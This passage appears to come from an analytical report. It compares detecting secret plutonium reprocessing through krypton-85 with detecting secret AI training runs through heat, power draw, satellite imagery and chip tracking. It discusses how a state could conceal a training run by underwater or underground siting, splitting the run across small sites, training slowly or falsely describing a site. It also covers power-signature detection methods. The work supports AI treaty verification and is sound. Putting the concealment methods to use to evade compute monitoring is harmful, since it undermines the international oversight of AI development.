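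The krypton-85 from 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium weighs only about 7.5 grams, but the plant would have to store it along with the other krypton it collected. An accident could release months' worth of krypton at once and produce a much denser plume than normal operation would.

As of 2018, no reprocessing plant was known to trap its krypton routinely, although plants in the United States and Japan had tried cryogenic distillation. The lack of routine trapping is only weak evidence that a secret plant could not do it, because commercial operators have little reason to pay for capture that no regulation requires. A government hiding a bomb programme would have a much stronger motive, and a small plant would have less gas to treat.

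### Working slowly or waiting

Separating plutonium slowly also reduces the signal and requires no new equipment. At 22 grams a day, the detectable plume is less than one percent as large as at 1,100 grams a day. But separating enough plutonium for a first bomb then takes a year instead of a week, which leaves more time for a defector, a satellite or an inspector to reveal the plant.

Letting the fuel cool before dissolving it reduces the krypton only gradually. A 90 percent reduction takes 36 years, and matching a system that captures 99 percent takes more than 70. A government that wanted a bomb quickly would not wait that long after irradiating new fuel.

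A country with old power-reactor fuel in storage may not have to wait for krypton-85 to decay. After 30 years, such fuel contains about 5 terabecquerels of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, just over a quarter of the amount in fuel fresh from a weapons reactor. Its plutonium is less suitable for bombs than weapon-grade plutonium, but it could still be used in them. Using this fuel would put less krypton in the air, but it might leave a gap in the records of international inspectors, who track spent fuel in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

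## What a large AI training run gives off and how it is measured from outside

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Using the trained model to answer people's questions is called inference.

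Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and a large run takes hundreds of trillions of trillions of them. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025.

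### Why the electricity comes out as heat

A data centre, the building that houses the chips, gives off nearly all the electricity it draws as heat, and it has to remove that heat as fast as the electricity comes in. The chips compute by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch pushes a little electric charge through material that resists it, which warms the chip. The fans and pumps that cool the chips also warm the air. An aluminium smelter puts some of its electricity into the chemistry of its product, but a training run produces only a file, and storing a file takes almost no energy.

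A large run can draw about 200 megawatts. Removing that much heat takes about 20 tonnes of air a second if the air warms by 10 degrees Celsius, or the evaporation of about 83 litres of water a second. Either method requires a lot of outdoor equipment.

The table lists what an outsider might observe. The ranges are approximate.

| Effect | What an outsider can observe | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Substations, power lines and gas turbines | Visible from orbit |
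| Power use over time | Readings from an electricity meter | On the site's own supply |
| Cooling equipment | Number and size of fans, chillers and cooling towers | Visible from orbit |
| Warm roofs and exhaust air | Thermal infrared images | From orbit for large sites, otherwise from a drone |
| Water use | Utility records, vapour above cooling towers | Records from anywhere, vapour from orbit in suitable weather |
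| Noise | Fans and turbines | About a kilometre |
| Electromagnetic effects | Changing currents in the chips' supply cables | On the cable or very close to it |

Noise from a compact source drops by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a bank of fans that measures 75 decibels at 30 metres would measure about 45 at a kilometre, a level that ordinary traffic can drown out. Magnetic fields fade faster because the currents flowing into and out of a chip largely cancel each other's fields at a distance.

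### From FLOP to megawatts

The energy that a run needs depends on how many operations the chips do for each joule of electricity:

FLOP per joule = peak speed of a chip × utilisation / power per chip

energy = total FLOP / FLOP per joule

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since it spends part of the time waiting for data.

A common outside estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The calculation that follows is arithmetic from assumptions, not a measurement. It assumes that xAI used Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, at 40 percent utilisation. It also assumes 1,400 watts for each chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Then

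990 trillion × 0.4 / 1,400 = 2.83 × 10^11 FLOP per joule

5 × 10^26 / (2.83 × 10^11) = 1.77 × 10^15 joules, or 490 gigawatt-hours

Over 100 days, this is an average of 205 megawatts and takes about 146,000 chips.

Epoch AI used a different method to estimate 310 gigawatt-hours. It estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one such chip working for an hour). To estimate the power per chip, it multiplied the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, then took three quarters of the result because chips seldom draw their maximum. That gives about 1,280 watts per chip, close to the 1,400 assumed above. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the chip-hours, since the assumptions above imply about 350 million.

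If 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million chip-hours are both right, each chip averaged 565 trillion operations a second. That would be 57 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, which is high for a run of this size, or 29 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, which is easier to believe. But Epoch AI warns that its estimates for Grok 4 rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

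| Change | Energy (gigawatt-hours) | Average power over 100 days (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 205 |
| Utilisation of 30 percent | 655 | 273 |
| Utilisation of 50 percent | 393 | 164 |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 246 | 102 |
| 1,280 watts per chip | 449 | 187 |
| Total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 295 | 123 |
| Epoch AI's energy estimate | 310 | 129 |

If the run lasted 100 days, its estimated power would be about 100 to 270 megawatts. Over 200 days, it would use the same energy at half the power. Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centres whose computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total, an average of 159 megawatts each. A run like Grok 4's would therefore occupy a typical large site for months.

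Water use is harder to infer. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 750 million litres, roughly a quarter of it to generate the electricity. For the rest, it assumed an average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. That would suit a site that relied on evaporation, since removing all the heat that way takes about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. But xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, also has air-cooled chillers, which don't have to evaporate any water, so the true figure may have been much lower.

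### Estimating a site's power from its cooling fans

Outsiders usually estimate a site's power from its equipment, then its computing capacity from its power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through news reports, company statements, building permits and satellite images. A warehouse can look much like a data centre from above, so they check for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

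Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the institute, told the news site 404 Media that they concentrate on cooling because it is a very useful clue to power consumption. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the resulting map. The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter. Specifications for hundreds of commercial products then tell them how much heat a unit of that kind can remove. The rest is simple:

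power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = power for computers × peak overhead factor

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. The peak overhead factor adds the electricity for cooling and other services, and Epoch AI normally sets it at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

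One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

Most checks are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. The researchers had adjusted the model using those same figures, so this range probably understates the error at a new site. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. According to a further analysis, 80 percent of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

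Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model's estimated power was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

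Combining sources helps in estimating a site's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six, including cooling equipment, substations and gas turbines. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 its estimate was 46 percent, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent, so the share it misses is very uncertain. Because the researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, the missing capacity is not necessarily hidden.

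Converting power to computing capacity also requires knowing which chips a site uses. Epoch AI often has to infer this from the site's owner and opening date. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both trends describe similar sites, computing capacity per watt doubles about every two years. An analyst who assumed chips two years out of date would underestimate a site's capacity by half.

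### What images of Ajman and Memphis showed

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested ordinary satellite photographs on two sites. At one of them, in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, Khazna was building a data centre with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site.

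On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. That image alone could not disprove the claim, but in late May and June builders were still covering the foundations with what looked like concrete slabs, and the structures seemed close to completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

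The second site was Colossus, which had about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published a satellite image marking an 8-megawatt substation and the location of a planned 150-megawatt one. The study identified a third substation, about as large as the planned one, and inferred that it could supply another 150 megawatts. In May 2025, the utility said that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had requested 150 more, which supported this inference.

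Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units gave 200 to 500 megawatts for the same site, a range that includes the expected 300 but is too wide to be a good test. The number of chips gives a better check. At Epoch AI's average of 1,280 watts per chip, 200,000 H100s would draw 256 megawatts, or about 340 at full power.

Aerial photographs also revealed gas turbines at Colossus. In 2024, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025 there were 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

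A power estimate also gives an upper limit on how much training a site can have done. At the efficiency assumed in the Grok 4 example, 300 megawatts for 100 days is enough for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the limit could be anywhere from 5 to 10 × 10^26 FLOP, and the site may have done much less. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary photographs are better for following construction than for judging activity, because a finished data centre looks much the same from one month to the next. Cars in the car park show only that staff are on site, and a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans are turning.

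### Heat as evidence that a plant is running

Analysts of nuclear programmes had already had to work out whether a finished plant was running. In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (2000), Zhang and von Hippel asked whether commercial satellites could confirm that reactors and uranium-enrichment plants had stopped making bomb material. They looked for vapour above cooling towers, warm water in rivers and lakes, and hot roofs.

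Vapour is visible in ordinary photographs. An American spy satellite photograph of two plutonium-production reactors at Seversk, in Siberia, taken on 15 September 1971, shows vapour in the tops of the operating cooling towers. Making a useful amount of plutonium in reactor fuel takes at least several weeks, so a satellite that returned every few days would have several chances to photograph the vapour. But vapour disappears quickly in dry desert air, and Zhang and von Hippel thought it would be difficult to confirm a shutdown of Israel's reactor at Dimona.

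Detecting warm water from a distance requires a thermal infrared camera. Thermal images of a lake beside the Mayak complex in the Urals showed water up to 10 degrees warmer than the rest of the lake in 1987, and up to 15 degrees warmer in 1993. All of Mayak's plutonium-production reactors had closed by then, so the heat presumably came from reactors making tritium. The images showed that a reactor was running, but not what it was making.

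The hot roofs were at gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping a uranium gas through thousands of barriers. This takes a lot of electricity, and the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, typically drew about 1,000 megawatts. Its roofs stood out clearly in a thermal image from March 1994 but much less clearly in one from February 1991, probably because a strong wind had cooled them. Vapour from the cooling towers still showed that the plant was running.

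A thermal image of the smaller Chinese plant in Lanzhou from February 1989 showed no detectable warming. China had stopped making weapon-grade uranium there in 1987, so the plant may have been closed, but it may also have been running without warming its roof enough for the satellite to detect. A sharper photograph from February 2000 showed no vapour, which was better evidence that the plant had stopped running.

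Centrifuge plants enrich uranium with about a tenth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion plants use. Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta probably gave off only 0.1 to 0.5 megawatts of heat, and its centrifuges could fit into a building covering at most a tenth of one pixel in the 1989 satellite's thermal images. Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the commercial thermal satellites of the time could not monitor the plant.

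Their figures allow a rough comparison with a data centre. The Ajman figure is its planned capacity divided by its planned area.

| Building | Heat per square metre of ground covered (watts) |
|---|---|
| Portsmouth diffusion plant | 2,600 |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant | 2,400 |
| Ajman data centre | 1,000 |
| Almelo centrifuge plant, Netherlands | 150 to 460 |
| Ordinary American office building | 70 |

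A data centre falls between the two kinds of enrichment plant. Its roof may still be fairly cool, because pipes carry most of the heat to the cooling units. A thermal camera therefore has to pick out the units themselves. An object smaller than one pixel is detectable if

its area × its extra temperature > area of one pixel × smallest detectable temperature difference

ASTER, an instrument launched in 1999, has pixels 90 metres across and a sensitivity of 0.2 degrees, so its detection threshold (pixel area times sensitivity) is about 1,600. A chiller that covers 30 square metres and is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings gives only 300 (area times temperature difference), so ASTER would miss it, though it might detect a group of six or more. A camera with 3.5-metre pixels would have a threshold of about 25 even if it could detect only 2-degree differences, so it would easily detect the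 single chiller.

The British company SatVu (2025) has built a thermal camera with pixels of that size. On 16 December 2025, it released an image of a large bitcoin mine, a data centre whose computers earn digital currency by doing calculations, in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu claims that the distinct heat signatures of the chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly show which parts were active. This is plausible, but SatVu sells such images, and its announcement includes no electricity records to check the claim against.

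SatVu also described the image as showing activity in near real time. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says that the satellite most likely took it in 2023, since it failed that December. SatVu did not name the mine, but Riot Platforms owns one in Rockdale that uses 700 megawatts. SatVu launched a replacement satellite on 30 March 2026. In its study, the Federation of American Scientists listed thermal imaging of working data centres as a topic for future research, though Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge when a site has started operating.

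Even a perfect thermal image could not distinguish a training run from a bitcoin mine or a data centre answering chatbot users' questions if all three used the same power, because each turns nearly all its electricity into heat.

### Telling training from other computing

Changes in power use over time can reveal more than the total. Training draws power steadily from hour to hour. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a large industrial load because thousands of chips run near full power for days or months, while power use for inference rises and falls with users' requests. But other work can also draw power steadily, so hourly readings are weak evidence of training.

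Power readings taken several times a second show a more distinctive pattern. During training, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results before starting the next step. Their power draw drops by about 30 percent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. At a 200-megawatt site, the load could swing by tens of megawatts. Grid engineers already know about these swings, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) cites industry reports on how to reduce them. It also notes that the power recordings behind studies of AI's effect on the grid are usually isolated or unreleased.

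Servers that train together also reach peak power together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier study of how many extra servers an operator could safely connect to the same power supply by relying on their peaks not coinciding. The margin was about 3 percent for training and about 21 percent for inference.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to find the one-second cycle with a single meter on a site's electricity supply. The length of the cycle drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so searching for one fixed frequency soon stops working. The method instead splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates the strength of each frequency in each one. It then looks for the strongest path from frame to frame, with a penalty for every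 jump in frequency. Training leaves a continuous path rather than the scattered patches left by inference.

In simulations where the operator did nothing to hide the training, this method detected it in at least 96 percent of five-minute samples, however much the cycle drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected it in 98 percent of samples when the cycle was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. Both had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, or about three false alarms a day at a site watched continuously. To reduce false alarms, the researchers also tested a rule that combines a whole day's samples, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day.

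The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out, and detection falls to about a third. Ordinary billing meters, which typically record energy over 15 minutes or longer, would miss the cycle.

Every power reading in this test was simulated. The training part used published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference part themselves and could not check it against real recordings. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than the simulated version, the false-alarm rate could be much higher. They mention one likely case, a data centre processing a large batch of requests in synchronised steps. Some chips' own power controls also produce a slow cycle.

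Actual measurements come from much closer to the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip trained 17 language models, ran inference on the same models, or did one of 25 other things, including sitting idle. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

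Training was easiest to recognise by a drop in power when the chip updates the model's parameters. The chip draws less power during this step than while calculating because the step depends mostly on moving data in and out of memory. Inference has no such step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a similar sensor, also on a single H200, to compare the chip's current with the work its operator has declared. Neither study shows how well the method would work on other kinds of chip or on thousands of chips at once.

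These sensors have to be on the operator's premises or on the site's power supply. An outsider cannot get the same information by measuring the heat the site gives off, because cooling water and metal take much longer than a second to warm up and cool down, which smooths out the one-second cycle before the heat reaches the outside air.

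## Whether AI training could be hidden, compared with plutonium production

A government secretly breaking an AI agreement would probably not let anyone install power meters or current sensors at its data centres, so other governments would have to rely on what they could observe from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two violations these governments might look for: an unauthorised data centre, and an unauthorised training run, which could take place in a known data centre.

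Analysts who used krypton-85 to monitor Soviet plutonium faced a similar problem. The table compares the gas with the heat from training.

| Question | Krypton-85 | Heat from AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator avoid it? | No, but a plant can trap it | No, and storing it is impractical |
| What else produces it? | Civilian and naval fuel, bomb tests | All computing and most industry |
| How far away can others detect it? | Worldwide for a large programme, often only tens of kilometres for a small plant | From orbit, if a satellite is looking at the right place |
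| Does it build up? | Yes, with a half-life of 10.8 years | No |
| Is it proportional to the product? | Yes, at 14 to 17 terabecquerels per kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium | Only for a given set of chips and algorithms |

### Getting rid of the heat

Fission always produces krypton-85, just as computing always produces heat, but the gas is easier to suppress because there is so little of it. Making the plutonium for a first bomb leaves only about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, which a plant could in principle trap and keep for decades. Nobody could store the heat from a large training run the same way. The 490 gigawatt-hours calculated for Grok 4 would add 10 degrees Celsius to 42 million cubic metres of water, roughly the volume of a lake ten metres deep and four square kilometres in area.

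Someone hiding a data centre would therefore have to release the heat somewhere less conspicuous. Wasil and colleagues mention underground sites and pumping the heat into a large body of water. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the extreme case of a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. They calculate that in most open coastal water, natural temperature variations would probably mask the surface warming.

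The sea would hide the heat, but laying the power cable would make the project conspicuous. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the kind of cable it would need, and other governments can track them. The chips would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians on land can often fix such faults quickly, but the operator of a sealed capsule has to raise it for repairs or install many spares. The largest working project that Teague and colleagues describe, off Shanghai, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and was not fully submerged. They think a state could more easily hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

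A state could also reduce the heat by training more slowly. Spreading the Grok 4 example over a year instead of 100 days would cut its average power from 205 to 56 megawatts and the number of chips from 146,000 to 40,000. A plant that separates plutonium slowly gains a similar advantage, but in both cases the longer schedule gives an informer more time to come forward. An AI developer also risks finishing with an outdated model, although that matters less if an agreement is slowing its rivals too.

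### Other sources of the same heat

Krypton-85 from submarine and power-station fuel complicated the estimates of Soviet plutonium. But a strong krypton-85 plume from a country with no declared reprocessing plant would be very hard to explain innocently. Heat that might come from AI training is weaker evidence because it has many possible innocent sources.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. The estimate is probably too low, because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. The US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. Some can draw 500 megawatts, more than twice the calculated average draw of Grok 4's training. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills also use large amounts of power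 day and night.

A government might therefore not need to hide its data centre. It could describe a training site as a cryptocurrency mine or a commercial cloud service. It could also run finished models for real customers on some of the chips and train a new model on the rest. Outsiders often cannot check such a description, even when they know a site well. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it, because AI companies rent computers from cloud providers and sometimes keep the arrangements secret.

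### How far the heat travels

Krypton-85 travels so far that American crews could sample Soviet gas from bases in Australia and Argentina. Warm air from a data centre becomes undetectable much sooner. If it leaves the site 10 degrees warmer than the surrounding air, it is only about a tenth of a degree warmer after mixing with a hundred times its mass of that air. Sunlight also heats the ground, delivering roughly 200 megawatts per square kilometre averaged over day and night.

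Warm water can carry heat further. Teague and colleagues cite a study that used satellites to track the plume from a Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres. But that station had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and discharged its water at the surface, in one place.

Infrared radiation from warm equipment reaches orbit, but only a camera pointed at the site can record it, and clouds block the view. Analysts who sampled air to estimate the world total of krypton-85 did not need to know where the Soviet plants were. Analysts using thermal images have to search for a suspicious site or already have one in mind, and someone hiding AI training can make the search harder by choosing a place where a warm building is normal.

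### What remains after the run

Because krypton-85 decays slowly, von Hippel and colleagues could estimate decades of Soviet plutonium production from what was still in the air. The heat from a training run leaves no such record. If the site burns gas, its carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, but generating 490 gigawatt-hours from gas releases only about 200,000 tonnes. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the world's annual emissions, too little to pick out of the total.

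Investigators who arrived after the training run would need other evidence, such as archived satellite images, electricity bills, purchase records and people's memories. Archived images can show when a data centre was finished but not what it computed. Wasil and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, suggest requiring AI chips to keep logs of their activity for inspectors to examine later. These logs could show much more than krypton did, including what kind of work the chips had done. But the Soviet Union could not take back krypton already in the air, whereas a suspected party would hold its own logs and might doctor them, or run the forbidden work on chips that keep none.

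### How much energy a given ability takes

The ratio of krypton-85 to plutonium varies only within limits that physicists can calculate, and does not change as technology improves. But the energy needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling because engineers improve chips and algorithms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that the computation chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Epoch AI's figures for data centres suggest a slower rate, about 1.4. The paper also cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. That estimate is highly uncertain, since the 95 percent range for the time it takes the required computation to halve is 5 to 14 months, or yearly factors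 of 5.3 down to 1.8. Ho and colleagues' data cover language models from 2012 to 2023, so the rate may since have changed.

The two improvements multiply. With the chip figure of 1.6, the energy needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 2.9 to 8.5 a year, most likely about 4.8. Two years later, matching a model that took 200 megawatts for 100 days would take about 9 megawatts for the same period, with a range of 3 to 24. A government that could not hide a frontier run might be able to reproduce its result in secret a few years later.

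Even among models released around the same time, a better model does not always take more computation to train. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. An analyst who used training energy to judge which model was better would probably have chosen GPT-4.5.

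Large data centres remain useful as training becomes more efficient, because a developer with more chips can use the same improvements to train a still better model. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors might therefore need to monitor only the largest users of computing if an agreement covers only the most capable models. If an agreement is meant to keep anyone from training a model that reaches a fixed level of ability, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. This is less of a problem for plutonium inspectors, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes much less.

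### How large a run inspectors would have to find

Whether a state could hide a forbidden training run depends greatly on where an agreement sets the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of total computation. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. The table converts these limits into chips and power using the same assumptions as the Grok 4 calculation.

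| Size of the run (FLOP) | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Average power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 292,000 | 409 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 146,000 | 205 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 |

A training run at the highest limit would need one of the larger data centres in the world, while one at the lowest would use about as much power as a few hundred American homes. The proposal with the lowest limit would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together give off about 22 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as ten electric kettles.

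Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres become much harder to detect physically below about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. Above that size, a data centre usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and very few American commercial buildings that small have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

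The limit of 10 megawatts comes mainly from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and an intelligence agency with better images might recognise smaller data centres. On the other hand, the owners of the data centres in the sample were presumably not trying to hide them.

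### Splitting a run across many sites

A government could keep each site small by dividing one training run among many sites, but developers usually train in one place because the chips have to keep exchanging results. After each step, every copy of the model needs the corrections that the other copies calculated. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is about two terabytes. Sending that between distant sites every second would take a connection of 16 terabits a second.

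Researchers have reduced this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. Combining them every 500 steps would reduce the average in this example to 32 gigabits a second. But the copies diverge between combinations, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

According to Scher and Thiergart, Google trained two leading models, Gemini 1 and 1.5, in several data centres at once. Public estimates for the Gemini training range from 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. But Google owns very fast connections between its data centres and could exchange results at every step, so its success does not show that many small sites with ordinary connections could train a model of that size.

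Training over ordinary internet connections has worked at a much smaller scale. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. It reported that the chips spent 96 percent of the time computing when all the sites were in the United States and 83 percent when they were spread around the world. These figures do not include any learning lost because the sites' copies of the model diverged. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the estimate for Grok 4, so it is weak evidence about how efficiently a frontier run could be split across sites.

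Estimates for larger runs are mostly assumptions. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 sites, at a cost 30 percent higher than at a single site. They chose that percentage to illustrate what a government could easily afford. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that splitting a run reduces efficiency very little, because they want verification plans that would work even under pessimistic conditions.

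Each of the 20 sites would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little for Clymer's program to recognise. But the government would have to keep all 20 secret. If each site had a 10 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that none would be found would be 12 percent. At 2 percent each, it would be 67 percent. Discovering one site would not necessarily expose the training run, because its 5,000 chips could be doing many other things.

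### The case that frontier training is too large to hide

The size of frontier training runs is a strong reason to doubt that a state could hide one. A run like Grok 4's takes about 15 times as many chips as the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The run's owner has to build a large power supply, install cooling for 200 megawatts and bring in well over 100,000 chips, and each job involves outside suppliers or visible construction. Putting the site underground would hide the finished building, but the owner would still have to excavate it, supply it with electricity and get rid of the heat.

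A capable state could also use evidence other than images. Wasil and colleagues list customs records, financial transactions, electricity data and whistleblowers, all of which it could use without the suspect government's permission. Rewards can persuade insiders to talk. The American securities regulator awarded $83 million to three people who had revealed misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. An employee at a secret government data centre would face much greater risks, but the project would need many employees, and it might take only one of them to reveal it.

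These methods have different weaknesses, so a site that evades one may still be found by another. A data centre in a mine may be invisible to a satellite, but its chips still have to be shipped there. If four methods each had an independent 40 percent chance of finding a site, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would find it. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a government that could silence its employees could probably falsify its electricity records too.

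Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic about detecting smaller sites, but they agree that 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide. Competition also makes detection more likely as long as developers keep building larger data centres, because a secret project small enough to hide would fall further behind the leaders.

### The case that secret computing would escape notice

Secret training might go unnoticed partly because outsiders have not located every AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million too, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. If these were comparable to H100s, they would be enough for six or seven simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size. Most are probably in ordinary use by smaller companies,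 but outsiders cannot be sure. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

Governments already have places to put such chips. Scher and Thiergart note that hundreds of existing data centres have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and that some belong to military or intelligence agencies that would resist inspection. A state can also use power supplies that do not appear in civilian records. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images show little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation mainly studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without recognisable features.

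A secret training run in a declared data centre would be the hardest violation to detect from outside, because the site's heat, power lines and deliveries would have an accepted explanation. Detection also gets harder every year as the energy needed for a given run falls. A run that now fills a conspicuous site may later fit into a small part of an ordinary one.

The evidence suggests that a very large new data centre would probably be detected even if its owner tried to disguise it, but that small sites and false descriptions of known sites would more likely escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten are least sure about sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, which they think a determined state might manage to hide. They acknowledge that deliberate concealment has received too little study. AFOAT-1 could test its filters at Sandstone by having crews look for debris from real explosions.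 Wasil and colleagues propose a similar test for AI, done on paper, in which one team plans a secret data centre and another works out how to find it.

### Counting chips from factory to site

Because of these difficulties, several authors would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Scher and Thiergart favour this approach because they doubt that inspectors would reliably find small sites, want to avoid inspecting the many data centres that do no AI work, and think the chip industry is concentrated enough to monitor.

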